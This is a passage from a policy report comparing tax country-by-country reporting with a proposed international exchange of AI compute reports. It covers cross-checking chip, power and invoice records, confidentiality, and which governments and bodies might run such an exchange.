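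Officials can compare a group's ratios in one country with those of the rest of the group, the industry or earlier years. The OECD advises against comparing one group directly with another, since no two are likely to be similar enough. Country totals can hide a suspicious company. If the hearing-aid group opened a call centre in Hub with 2,000 staff and no profit, profit per employee there would fall from €15 million to about €90,000, although nothing about the patents had changed.

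When software flags a group, an official should review the case by hand. The official can read the group's explanations on the form and compare its figures with the master file, the local file, tax returns, customs data, published accounts and information from other countries. The official in Works must also decide whether the problem concerns Works. It does here, because the factory sells to the company in Hub. If it didn't, the official could alert another country's tax authority but should not raise the factory's tax bill.

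The OECD encourages officials to ask the company for an explanation at this stage. An audit may follow, and any change to the tax bill needs evidence from outside the report, such as the contract for the patents.

Under the IRS's *Country-by-Country (CbC) Report in the Transfer Pricing Risk Analysis Process* (2022), a guide for its staff, examiners may ask for the documents behind a figure if it bears on a tax question. They should not audit the form or ask the company to reconcile it with its tax return or financial statements. This spares companies work, since their accounts may not be final when they fill in the form. But a wrong figure may go unnoticed unless it conflicts with something else the examiner has seen.

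### How often officials use the reports

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending and policies, visited five member states and published its findings in 2021. It picked ten country-by-country reports in each state, covering 2016 and 2017, and checked how officials had used them. Officials had not used 30 of the 50 reports. They had matched the other 20 to taxpayers and run a risk analysis on ten of those, which found no major risks. They had used only two reports in follow-up work on a company's tax.

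Authorities made much better use of spontaneous exchange. The auditors examined 50 items that officials abroad had chosen to send, and the receiving authorities had reviewed and followed up every one. The senders had already judged each item useful, whereas automatic exchange delivers reports in bulk and leaves the recipient to sort them.

The auditors also found that all five countries relied on companies' goodwill to file, and did too little to check whether every group required to report had done so. A tax office can start from published accounts, which often show whether a group's revenue exceeds €750 million. Nobody publishes a similar figure for a company's yearly computing, so a regulator would find it harder to list the companies that ought to file compute reports.

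The audit covered the system's first two years. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on administrative cooperation* (2026), an evaluation covering 2018 to 2023 found that authorities increasingly match and use the information they exchange, though they still have trouble identifying taxpayers automatically. The evaluation covered several kinds of tax information together, so it does not show how much the use of country-by-country reports has improved.

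There is less evidence from the United States. In January 2017 the GAO, Congress's audit office, thought the reports might reduce profit shifting by giving authorities more consistent information. That September the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA) criticised the IRS's use of information from foreign governments in general, in *Exchange of Information Capabilities Are Underutilized by the Internal Revenue Service*. Both wrote before the first exchange, and neither seems to have audited the IRS's use of the reports since.

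The IRS guide, written almost four years after exchanges began, does not cover how to use reports from abroad. An examiner who wants data on a foreign group must complete a training course and email a specialist team, which sends back a spreadsheet.

### Penalties for not filing

Each country sets its own penalties. In the United States, a group risks a fine if it files no report on its foreign companies, or files one that is materially incomplete or inaccurate. The IRS can also generally audit the group's whole tax return for that year until three years after it files the report. If the group shows reasonable cause, only the items related to the report stay open to audit that long. For a group with billions in revenue, the longer audit period is probably a greater worry than the fine.

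Fines deter companies only if officials impose them, and the evidence from bank-account reporting is discouraging. All five countries that the European Court of Auditors visited could fine banks for failing to report, but none had. American taxpayers must also declare their own foreign assets. Bloomberg Government's *Watchdog Slams IRS Effort on Foreign-Asset Reporting Scofflaws* reports that inspectors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the IRS had not charged any of 241 non-compliant taxpayers the initial $10,000 penalty. Most received educational letters that did not require an answer. The IRS replied that the inspectors had overlooked fundamental aspects of its enforcement. PwC reports that the European Commission's evaluation called for stronger penalties.

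A compute law could borrow the American rule on time limits. If a developer left a site off its report, the regulator could reopen all of that year's figures until some years after the developer corrected the report.

### Who else has a record of the chips

Nobody seems to have published a procedure for checking a company's computing country by country. Evidence would most likely come from chip sellers, electricity suppliers, compute providers and inspectors in the host country. In the earlier example, a developer based in Home trains a model on 50,000 chips in Fjord, 30,000 in Plain and 20,000 in Delta.

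| Evidence | What it can limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and installation | Number and type of chips at a site | Who uses them, and how much |
| Power supply | Number of chips running at once | Chip type, user and purpose |
| Provider's invoices | Hours each customer rented | Whether the customer used them, and for what |
| Inspection by the host country | Chips present and running that day | What they did earlier in the year |

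Suppose sellers' records show that 26,000 chips went to the building in Delta, where the developer declared 20,000. The other 6,000 could perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed, more than seven times the EU's threshold for a single model. But they might be spares, still in boxes, or in use by another tenant. Sales records also become less reliable as chips change hands, and they miss smuggled chips. If data centres recorded serial numbers when they installed chips, officials could check them against sellers' records.

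**Power.** At 1.4 kilowatts each, Delta's 20,000 chips need about 28 megawatts, so a site with a 28-megawatt connection could not run 40,000 of them. The connection limits total computing less tightly. By the earlier estimates, 28 megawatts would run only about 16,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but those would do roughly twice as much computing as Delta's 20,000. An official would therefore need to know the chip type as well as the meter reading to estimate a site's computing.

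The list of large tenants suggested earlier could also reveal a company that had filed nothing. If a listed tenant in Delta belonged to a group based in Home, Home's regulator could check whether that group had filed a report.

If providers' records showed that they had billed the developer for 69 million chip-hours and it had declared 50 million, the regulator could ask about the 19 million difference. The developer might have paid for reserved chips it didn't use, or counted a late-December bill in a different year.

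Comparing records works only if officials can tell that they concern the same company. In the EU, only 70% of the reported bank accounts held by individuals came with a tax number, and 73% of those held by companies came with a registration number. The countries that had analysed their data matched between 70% and 95% of it to their taxpayers, and the best results generally took a lot of manual work. Matching by hand would be manageable for a few dozen AI developers, but not if each rented computing through several companies with unfamiliar names. The European Commission has proposed letting tax authorities use an existing EU company identifier as verified identification. A compute report and a provider's invoice could both carry the identifier of the developer's ultimate parent.

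Delta's inspectors could enter the building, count the chips, read their serial numbers and see whether they were running. If they arrived in October, they would need the operator's logs to find out what the chips had done in March.

Tax authorities' powers stop at the border, but two or more countries can combine theirs through simultaneous controls, in which they audit the same taxpayer or related taxpayers at the same time. EU countries started 660 of these controls between 2014 and 2018, and the European Court of Auditors found those it examined generally very effective. For compute, Delta could count chips in the same week that Home demanded the developer's records, leaving the developer little time to make the two match.

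Ordinary requests between governments would be slower. Over the same years, 59% of replies to tax requests in the EU arrived within the six-month deadline. A 29-day training run would end long before that deadline.

### The most a fleet can do in a year

A year has 8,760 hours, so 100,000 chips offer at most 876 million chip-hours. If a developer declares more than that, either its hours or its chip count must be wrong. If it declares less, the difference needs explaining. In this invented set of figures, the chips in Delta start work on 1 March and the developer rents out some capacity to other companies:

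| | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for a full year | 876 |
| Delta's 20,000 chips before 1 March | −28 |
| Declared: the training run of 10^26 FLOP | −69 |
| Declared: answering customers and all other work | −551 |
| Rented to other companies | −70 |
| Idle time, tests and repairs, assumed to be 10% of available hours | −85 |
| Unexplained | 73 |

The unexplained hours would be enough for a second training run as large as the declared one. But they would disappear if the chips had been idle 19% of the time instead of 10%, which could happen if a network failed or customers used the service less than the developer expected. The regulator would have a reason to ask for the maintenance logs, but no evidence yet of a second run.

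The calculation depends on the number of chips. A developer that declared only 80,000 would lower its ceiling to 701 million chip-hours. This could eliminate the unexplained hours even if the developer reported truthfully how it used those 80,000. Officials would therefore have to check the chip count against sales and power records before relying on the ceiling.

The size of the fleet also matters, because the calculation is better at exposing a run that is large relative to the company's fleet than one that merely crosses a legal threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take about 7 million chip-hours on these chips, or 0.8% of the fleet's yearly ceiling. A small error in the estimate of idle time would be enough to hide it. For INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia, the same run would take up 14% of the yearly ceiling.

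### Missing sites and mislabelled hours

The hearing-aid group would have to leave out a company with 12 employees to keep Hub's €180 million of profit off its tax form, while the developer would have to leave out 50,000 chips drawing about 70 megawatts to keep its Fjord site off a compute report. The chip seller, the customs office, the electricity supplier and the owner of the building could all have records of those chips, and most of them would have no stake in the developer's report. A regulator that could see those records would have a good chance of noticing the omission. Half of a training run is also too much computing to move unnoticed to another site.

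Hiding the purpose of the computing takes no such effort, as the earlier case of a developer's own data centre showed. If 69 million of the 551 million hours in the table had gone into another model but been declared as answering customers and other work, the number of chips, the electricity bills and the total hours would not change.

A regulator could adapt the profit-per-employee ratio by calculating revenue, or requests answered, per chip-hour. The ratio would be unusually low if a developer claimed to use many chip-hours serving customers but had few customers. A low ratio could also have an innocent explanation, since free users bring in no revenue and failed experiments answer no requests.

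The home regulator would need the developer's internal records to settle the matter, such as the schedules that assign chips to jobs, training logs, and budgets that managers approved before the inquiry began. It would need legal power to demand these records from the parent company and question the staff who kept them, much as a tax auditor has to obtain the patent contract.

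## Whether governments would agree to exchange compute reports

A home regulator could obtain the parent company's compute report under its own law, but it would need other governments for the records that might expose a false report, such as the number of chips installed in Delta or the hours a provider in Plain had billed. Country-by-country reports go from the parent's country to the countries that host its subsidiaries. The most useful records in a compute exchange would go the other way, as bank records do, from the country where the chips are to the country where the developer is based.

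Nobody seems to have argued in print that governments would agree to this. The tax experience suggests a case with four premises:

1. Home governments want to know about the computing their companies use abroad.
2. Host countries would collect the records and send them.
3. Governments can keep the records secret and use them only as agreed.
4. Governments that want the exchange can bring in countries that stay out.

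### What home governments want to know

Governments joined the tax exchange because they expected revenue, and almost any country with foreign companies could hope to collect some. Exchanging compute reports offers no such common reward. A safety regulator wants to hear about a powerful model before its release, a security agency wants to know where valuable models and chips are, and an export-control office wants to know who is using the chips it has restricted.

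The safety regulator mainly wants data on its own country's developers, while the export-control office wants data on other countries' developers. The system for exchanging bank records would suit only the safety regulator, because it sends each record to the account holder's country. If Malaysia copied that rule for computing, it would send the record of a Chinese company's rented chips to China, and the United States, which has shown the most interest in those rentals, would receive nothing.

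Washington has shown much less interest in its own developers' computing. President Trump revoked the order that called for the training reports in January 2025. In September 2026 he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that doesn't ask its developers for compute reports has none to check against foreign records.

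But the same administration has begun to collect data on computing abroad for export control. The chip rule of November 2026 lets American companies in five countries receive advanced chips without a licence only if the exporter files monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). To measure how much capacity a data centre supplies to Chinese companies, the rule adds together sites that are networked to share work. A compute report would have to add sites together in the same way to show a run divided between Fjord, Plain and Delta.

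Trump has also talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says it is unclear how his comments may become policy. If they do, officials would first have to find out what those data centres are doing.

The European Union has the clearest interest in safety data of any government. Developers of large models already have to notify it, and the notice would need only one more line, for the location of the chips. However, many of these developers are American or Chinese, so the EU would be using access to its market to obtain data that their home governments may not want to share.

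Governments want data on offshore computing, but the most active one mainly wants data on another country's companies, which weakens the basis for an exchange.

### Why a host country would send records

Tax havens gained nothing by reporting foreigners' accounts to their home governments. They agreed to do so after the G20 threatened sanctions and American law put their banks' income from the United States at risk. A country that hosts data centres has a similar reason not to share compute reports, since it could lose investment. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Of its 117 approved projects, 55 had begun operating by November 2026, so investors could still take some of the others elsewhere. Heim and colleagues expect some governments to promote light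 regulation to attract this business, and compare them with Ireland, which drew multinationals with low corporate tax rates.

Even a government willing to exchange reports may not have the records. Malaysia's trade ministry had no details from data centre operators about their China-based customers when its minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, answered a local newspaper's questions in late November (The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026)). Operators had never had to disclose this information, and most had promised their customers confidentiality.

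Malaysia nevertheless moved quickly under American pressure. On 12 November, four days before Washington released its chip rule, Johari announced a law requiring data centres to disclose their electricity use and chip imports. After the rule came out, he told operators to comply with it. His ministry has since begun gathering customer information too. The disclosure requirement will cover only chips subject to American export controls, which shows that Malaysia expects to answer questions from the United States. A safety regulator in another country that asked about training on Chinese chips in Malaysia would probably get no help.

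Johari also said that American authorities wanting confirmation "can always check with the government" (The Vanguard USA, *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*, 2026). In tax terms, this is an informal kind of exchange on request, which shares far less information than sending every record each year. The Malaysian government expects to put its data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027, so operators will have no general legal duty to disclose until then at the earliest.

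A country that started reporting on the data centers it hosts might lose less business than tax havens did when they agreed to share information. After the treaties of 2009, depositors could move their money to another haven in a few days. A developer can stop renting a data center when its contract expires, but it can't move the building, and the chips and power it would need elsewhere may already be committed to other customers. The host would lose some new projects to countries that don't report, but it would keep most of its existing business.

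Operators will also have to collect much of the data anyway. Under the American rule, chip exporters should keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that operators may have to ask about their customers' customers and that existing contracts may not entitle them to answers. Once an operator has this information, passing it to its own government takes little extra work.

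But the rule also lets Washington obtain the data without the host government, because the data centre gives it to the chip seller and the Bureau of Industry and Security can ask the seller for it. If this works, Washington has less reason to sign an exchange agreement that would oblige it to share data in return.

### The trade that Heim and colleagues suggested

The closest published proposal to a compute exchange is a short passage in which Heim and colleagues would let American providers report a customer from an allied country to that country's government instead of to the US government. The United States could make this "contingent on some level of information exchange between the US and partner government".

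If a French developer rented 10,000 chips from Amazon in Virginia, Amazon would report the rental to the French government, which would pass part of the information to the US government. France would gain a second record of its developer's computing, something home regulators lack. The United States would learn something about a foreign user of American chips without demanding data directly from a French company. Heim and colleagues hoped the offer of such an exchange would encourage similar countries to adopt the same rules.

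The passage leaves the hardest terms open. It doesn't specify how much information France would have to send or whether American officials could use it for export control. It also doesn't cover the opposite case, in which an American developer rents computing power from a French provider. Under tax agreements, the United States receives more bank data than it sends, which is a reason to settle these questions in advance.

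The proposal also depended on the reporting requirement in the 2023 American order, which has since been revoked. Heim and colleagues offered allies a more acceptable way of meeting that requirement. Because the cloud rule was never completed either, Amazon has no general duty to report the French developer to anyone. An ally could revive the idea. The EU, for example, could require any provider serving a European developer to report to that developer's government, although an American provider would probably resist unless Washington agreed.

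### Keeping chip counts and training plans secret

A compute report could do more damage than a country-by-country tax report, which can embarrass a company and reveal something about its margins. A list of runs would forewarn rivals, and chip counts by site would help a foreign military estimate a country's capacity for AI work and give spies and saboteurs a list of possible targets.

The tax system's confidentiality checks were designed to protect tax data from criminals and careless officials. They may be too weak to protect compute data that another government's intelligence service would want to steal.

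Governments might also misuse the data themselves. Heim and colleagues say states would have strong incentives to do this with any access they gained through compute oversight. They point out that China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens and companies to assist the intelligence services when directed to. They also note that in 2022 the US government used surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to between 42,000 and 43,996 accounts.

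In tax, the appropriate-use rule works because governments can agree that calculating a tax bill from the form is misuse. They may not be able to agree on what counts as misuse of compute reports. If Malaysia told Washington that a Chinese company was training on 5,000 restricted chips, Washington could cut off the data centre's supply of chips. American officials would regard that as the purpose of the data, while Chinese officials would regard it as an attack on a Chinese company.

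Privacy law is a limited obstacle to exchanging compute reports, because a developer's chip-hours aren't personal data. The names of a small customer's directors and owners would be, but a report that identified only the company and its ultimate parent would avoid most of this problem. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, though, and Heim and colleagues expect similar disputes over compute reporting.

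Governments could reduce the danger by sharing less. The table compares a full confidential report with two alternatives.

| Form of disclosure | What a rival could learn | What a home regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential exchange of company reports | Nothing, unless an official leaks them or a hacker steals them | Compare each site and run with other records |
| Published totals for each country | Little where many companies operate; a competitor's exact figure where only two do | Notice unusual growth, but not check a company |
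| Published company reports | Sites, chips and runs | Compare them with its own records, with help from journalists and researchers |

Country totals can reveal a single company's figures. If Delta announces that AI developers used 50,000 chips there and only two developers rent in Delta, the one that used 20,000 can work out that the other used 30,000. Many countries already withhold their tax totals for this reason. There are far fewer AI developers than multinationals, so most countries would have to withhold their compute totals or publish them only in broad ranges.

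Having companies publish the reports themselves would be simpler to organise, because it needs no exchange agreement or secure network. It would also give the information to countries that never qualified to receive confidential data. Companies already publish part of this information when it suits them. OpenAI announced its planned cluster in Abu Dhabi, and Meta published figures that outsiders can use to calculate Llama 3.1's training compute. Neither company has published a list of its current runs, which would be much more useful to a rival.

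It would therefore make sense to treat sites and runs differently. In the tax system, Works receives the whole form because it needs to see the profit in Hub. Plain's government doesn't need to know what the developer is training in Fjord. It could receive only the line about Plain and reply with what its own records show, and the list of runs would stay with the home regulator. A leak in Plain would then reveal only one site. But only the home regulator could recognise a divided run, so the other governments would have to trust it to act on what it saw.

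Technology might eventually reduce that need for trust. Some AI chips can run a customer's work in a sealed mode, called confidential computing, in which the hardware confirms chosen facts about the work and hides the rest. In principle, a developer could prove to a regulator that a training run used less than 10^25 FLOP without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues say that nobody has fully validated such techniques in commercial use, and that researchers have studied them less for training than for other uses.

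### Chips as the lever on countries that stay out

Tax havens came under pressure mainly from blacklists, which threatened a country's reputation and its dealings with large economies, and from FATCA's withholding tax, which threatened banks directly. Both worked best against small jurisdictions that needed access to larger markets. The European Union has kept a blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions since 2017. The United States has never been on the list, although it hasn't joined the Common Reporting Standard. It also obtained an exemption for its companies from parts of the global minimum tax.

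For compute, the obvious way to get governments to agree is through the supply of chips. Heim and colleagues discuss a "club approach", in which a country would have to adopt agreed oversight rules to receive the most advanced chips. They compare it with banking, where a country must comply with international rules against money laundering to have unimpeded access to the American system.

The United States has since adopted part of this approach. When it reviews chip licences, it considers how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates enforcement with American officials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It is considering penalties including import restrictions, new licence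 requirements and a lower status in the American export-control system.

Licences also allow finer distinctions than a blacklist. The November rule sets a presumption of denial for most advanced chips going to China and a presumption of approval for the United Arab Emirates, with case-by-case review in between. A government could use the same scale for reporting, approving chip exports faster to countries that send records than to those that don't.

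FATCA's withholding tax applied to each payment, so a bank that stopped reporting would have started losing money immediately. A chip licence is weaker in this respect because a data centre can run the chips it already has for years. The November rule tries to cover installed chips by requiring a new licence if their use changes, and by giving centres that already supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies 90 days to obtain one. A centre that ignores the rule faces restrictions on future deliveries, which would matter most to an operator planning to expand.

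A larger attempt to use access to chips as leverage has already failed. The AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries worldwide into tiers for chip supply, but the Trump administration dropped it in 2025 amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster. Heim and colleagues had warned that a club based on access to chips could hurt the American semiconductor industry and would work only while the United States and its allies kept their lead in chips. Large Chinese companies are already shifting their spending to domestic chips, and India, Japan and Britain want more computing capacity of their own, which could reduce their interest in common rules.

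The greater weakness is that only a few governments have this leverage. Washington can press Malaysia to report on Chinese tenants, but Malaysia has no similar way to get reports from Washington on American developers. The EU has some leverage because developers that want European customers must already report their training compute. Other governments would have to rely on persuasion or require reports from operators in their own territory.

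That last option resembles local filing, and it may be the most practical protection for a host. If a developer's home government refuses to share anything, the host could require the data centre or the developer's subsidiary to disclose what it does there. The host would learn only about sites in its own territory unless it could obtain the whole group's report.

### Who could run the exchange

Governments send country-by-country reports directly to each other rather than through a central international database, while the OECD maintains the common format and organises the reviews. A compute exchange could need equally little central administration, but some organisation would have to write the definitions and judge whether each country followed them. The main candidates and models for this role are the OECD, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and international aviation regulation.

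The OECD already runs a reporting system for AI companies. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023, and has invited voluntary public reports since February 2025. By late November 2025 it had received 24, nine of them from Japan and seven from the United States. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the people who design or use the system.

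The form has 39 questions in seven sections, on topics such as risk management, security and governance. It sets no format or length, and the reports run from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. Bogen and colleagues found that this freedom encouraged very different organisations to take part but made their answers difficult to compare. Bogen and colleagues also want stronger verification of the information.

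These problems would defeat the purpose of a report meant to expose inconsistencies. An official can't compare the chip-hours reported for a country with a provider's invoices if one company includes idle hours and another only describes its commitment to efficiency. A compute report would need fixed boxes and definitions, like the first table of the tax form. The OECD knows how to write such a form, and 57 countries belong to the group that supports the Hiroshima process. But none of the 24 reports came from a Chinese organisation, and because reporting is voluntary, a developer that wanted to hide a run could decline to take part.

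Heim and colleagues prefer the FATF as a model. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering, has countries review each other, and publicly names those with serious weaknesses, which leads banks to treat business with them as riskier. A similar body for compute could share information and align enforcement. An important difference, in Heim and colleagues' view, is that most governments want to stop organised crime and terrorist financing, while some may doubt that AI is dangerous or may profit from loose rules.

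Under a model like aviation's, governments would exchange much less data. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether each country's regulator can enforce them. The United States also assesses foreign regulators itself. After the United States downgraded Malaysia's regulator in November 2019, Malaysian airlines could not add flights there until it restored the rating in October 2022.

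Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international AI organisation should certify countries in a similar way. Members would limit trade with uncertified countries, including exports of specialised chips. If this were applied to offshore computing, Home would need to know only that Plain had competent inspectors with the power to demand records, and wouldn't need to check each data centre there.

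Companies might accept certification more readily because their records would stay with one regulator, but Home would learn less. A certificate for Plain wouldn't show how much computing a particular developer's run used there, so Home still couldn't check the developer's report or find a run divided among three certified countries. Certification would work better as a condition for joining an exchange, like the confidentiality assessment for tax.

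### The American–Chinese dialogue

An exchange covering most large-scale AI training would need both the United States and China. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments' texts appear in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

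The agenda has since become a little more specific. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

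Neither side has mentioned reporting training runs or chips. An incident channel resembles spontaneous exchange, in which a government decides what to tell the other. It could be useful in an emergency without requiring either government to reveal its companies' routine computing.

The chip dispute makes anything broader unlikely for now. Washington released its rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed it, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures if the two sides found no solution, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Any report Beijing sent on its companies' training in South-East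 Asia would show Washington where the new rule was failing.

Tax is also a discouraging precedent. The two governments have had a tax treaty for decades and still have no published arrangement for exchanging country-by-country reports, which are much less sensitive than compute reports would be.

### A few allies or the whole world

A small group of countries could start much sooner. Ten countries form 45 pairs, and governments could check ten security systems thoroughly and agree more easily on what counts as misuse. The tax exchange also began with a fraction of its present members.

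If only a small group of governments exchanged reports, companies could also move their computing to countries outside it. When some tax havens signed treaties and others didn't, deposits moved to those that hadn't signed. Heim and colleagues expect providers and customers to respond similarly to rules that apply in only one country, and they think risky projects would move to places with less scrutiny. A shortage of suitable sites would make the largest runs slower to move, but a run just above 10^25 FLOP needs only a few thousand chips for a couple of months.

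Which countries join therefore matters more than how many. A group of the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan would contain many developers and a large share of the world's data centres, but would miss much of the capacity that the developers' governments know least about. Adding Malaysia, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates would bring in some of the main offshore sites. Those three have few large developers operating abroad, so they would send many records and receive hardly any. The United States, if willing, could offer them faster chip licences in return.

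China would see such a group as an extension of the export controls, especially if its members sent data on Chinese tenants to Washington. South-East Asian governments that want both American chips and Chinese customers might therefore refuse to join. They might accept a narrower rule, under which each host reports a tenant only to the tenant's own government. Washington would then learn about American developers in Malaysia, and Beijing about Chinese ones. This would meet the home regulator's need but give nothing new to the export-control office, which at present wants the data most and has chips to bargain with.

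Two governments could try the narrow rule without founding an organisation. France and the United States have exchanged tax reports for years under joint statements that they renew every year or two. In a similar statement on computing, each government could promise to tell the other, once a year, which of the other's companies had used more than 10 megawatts of computing on its territory. The list would be short, and either side could stop after a year. But the tax statements rest on a treaty that allows officials to share taxpayers' records. No equivalent treaty seems to exist for data-centre customers, so each government would first need legal authority to give a company's confidential records to a foreign regulator.
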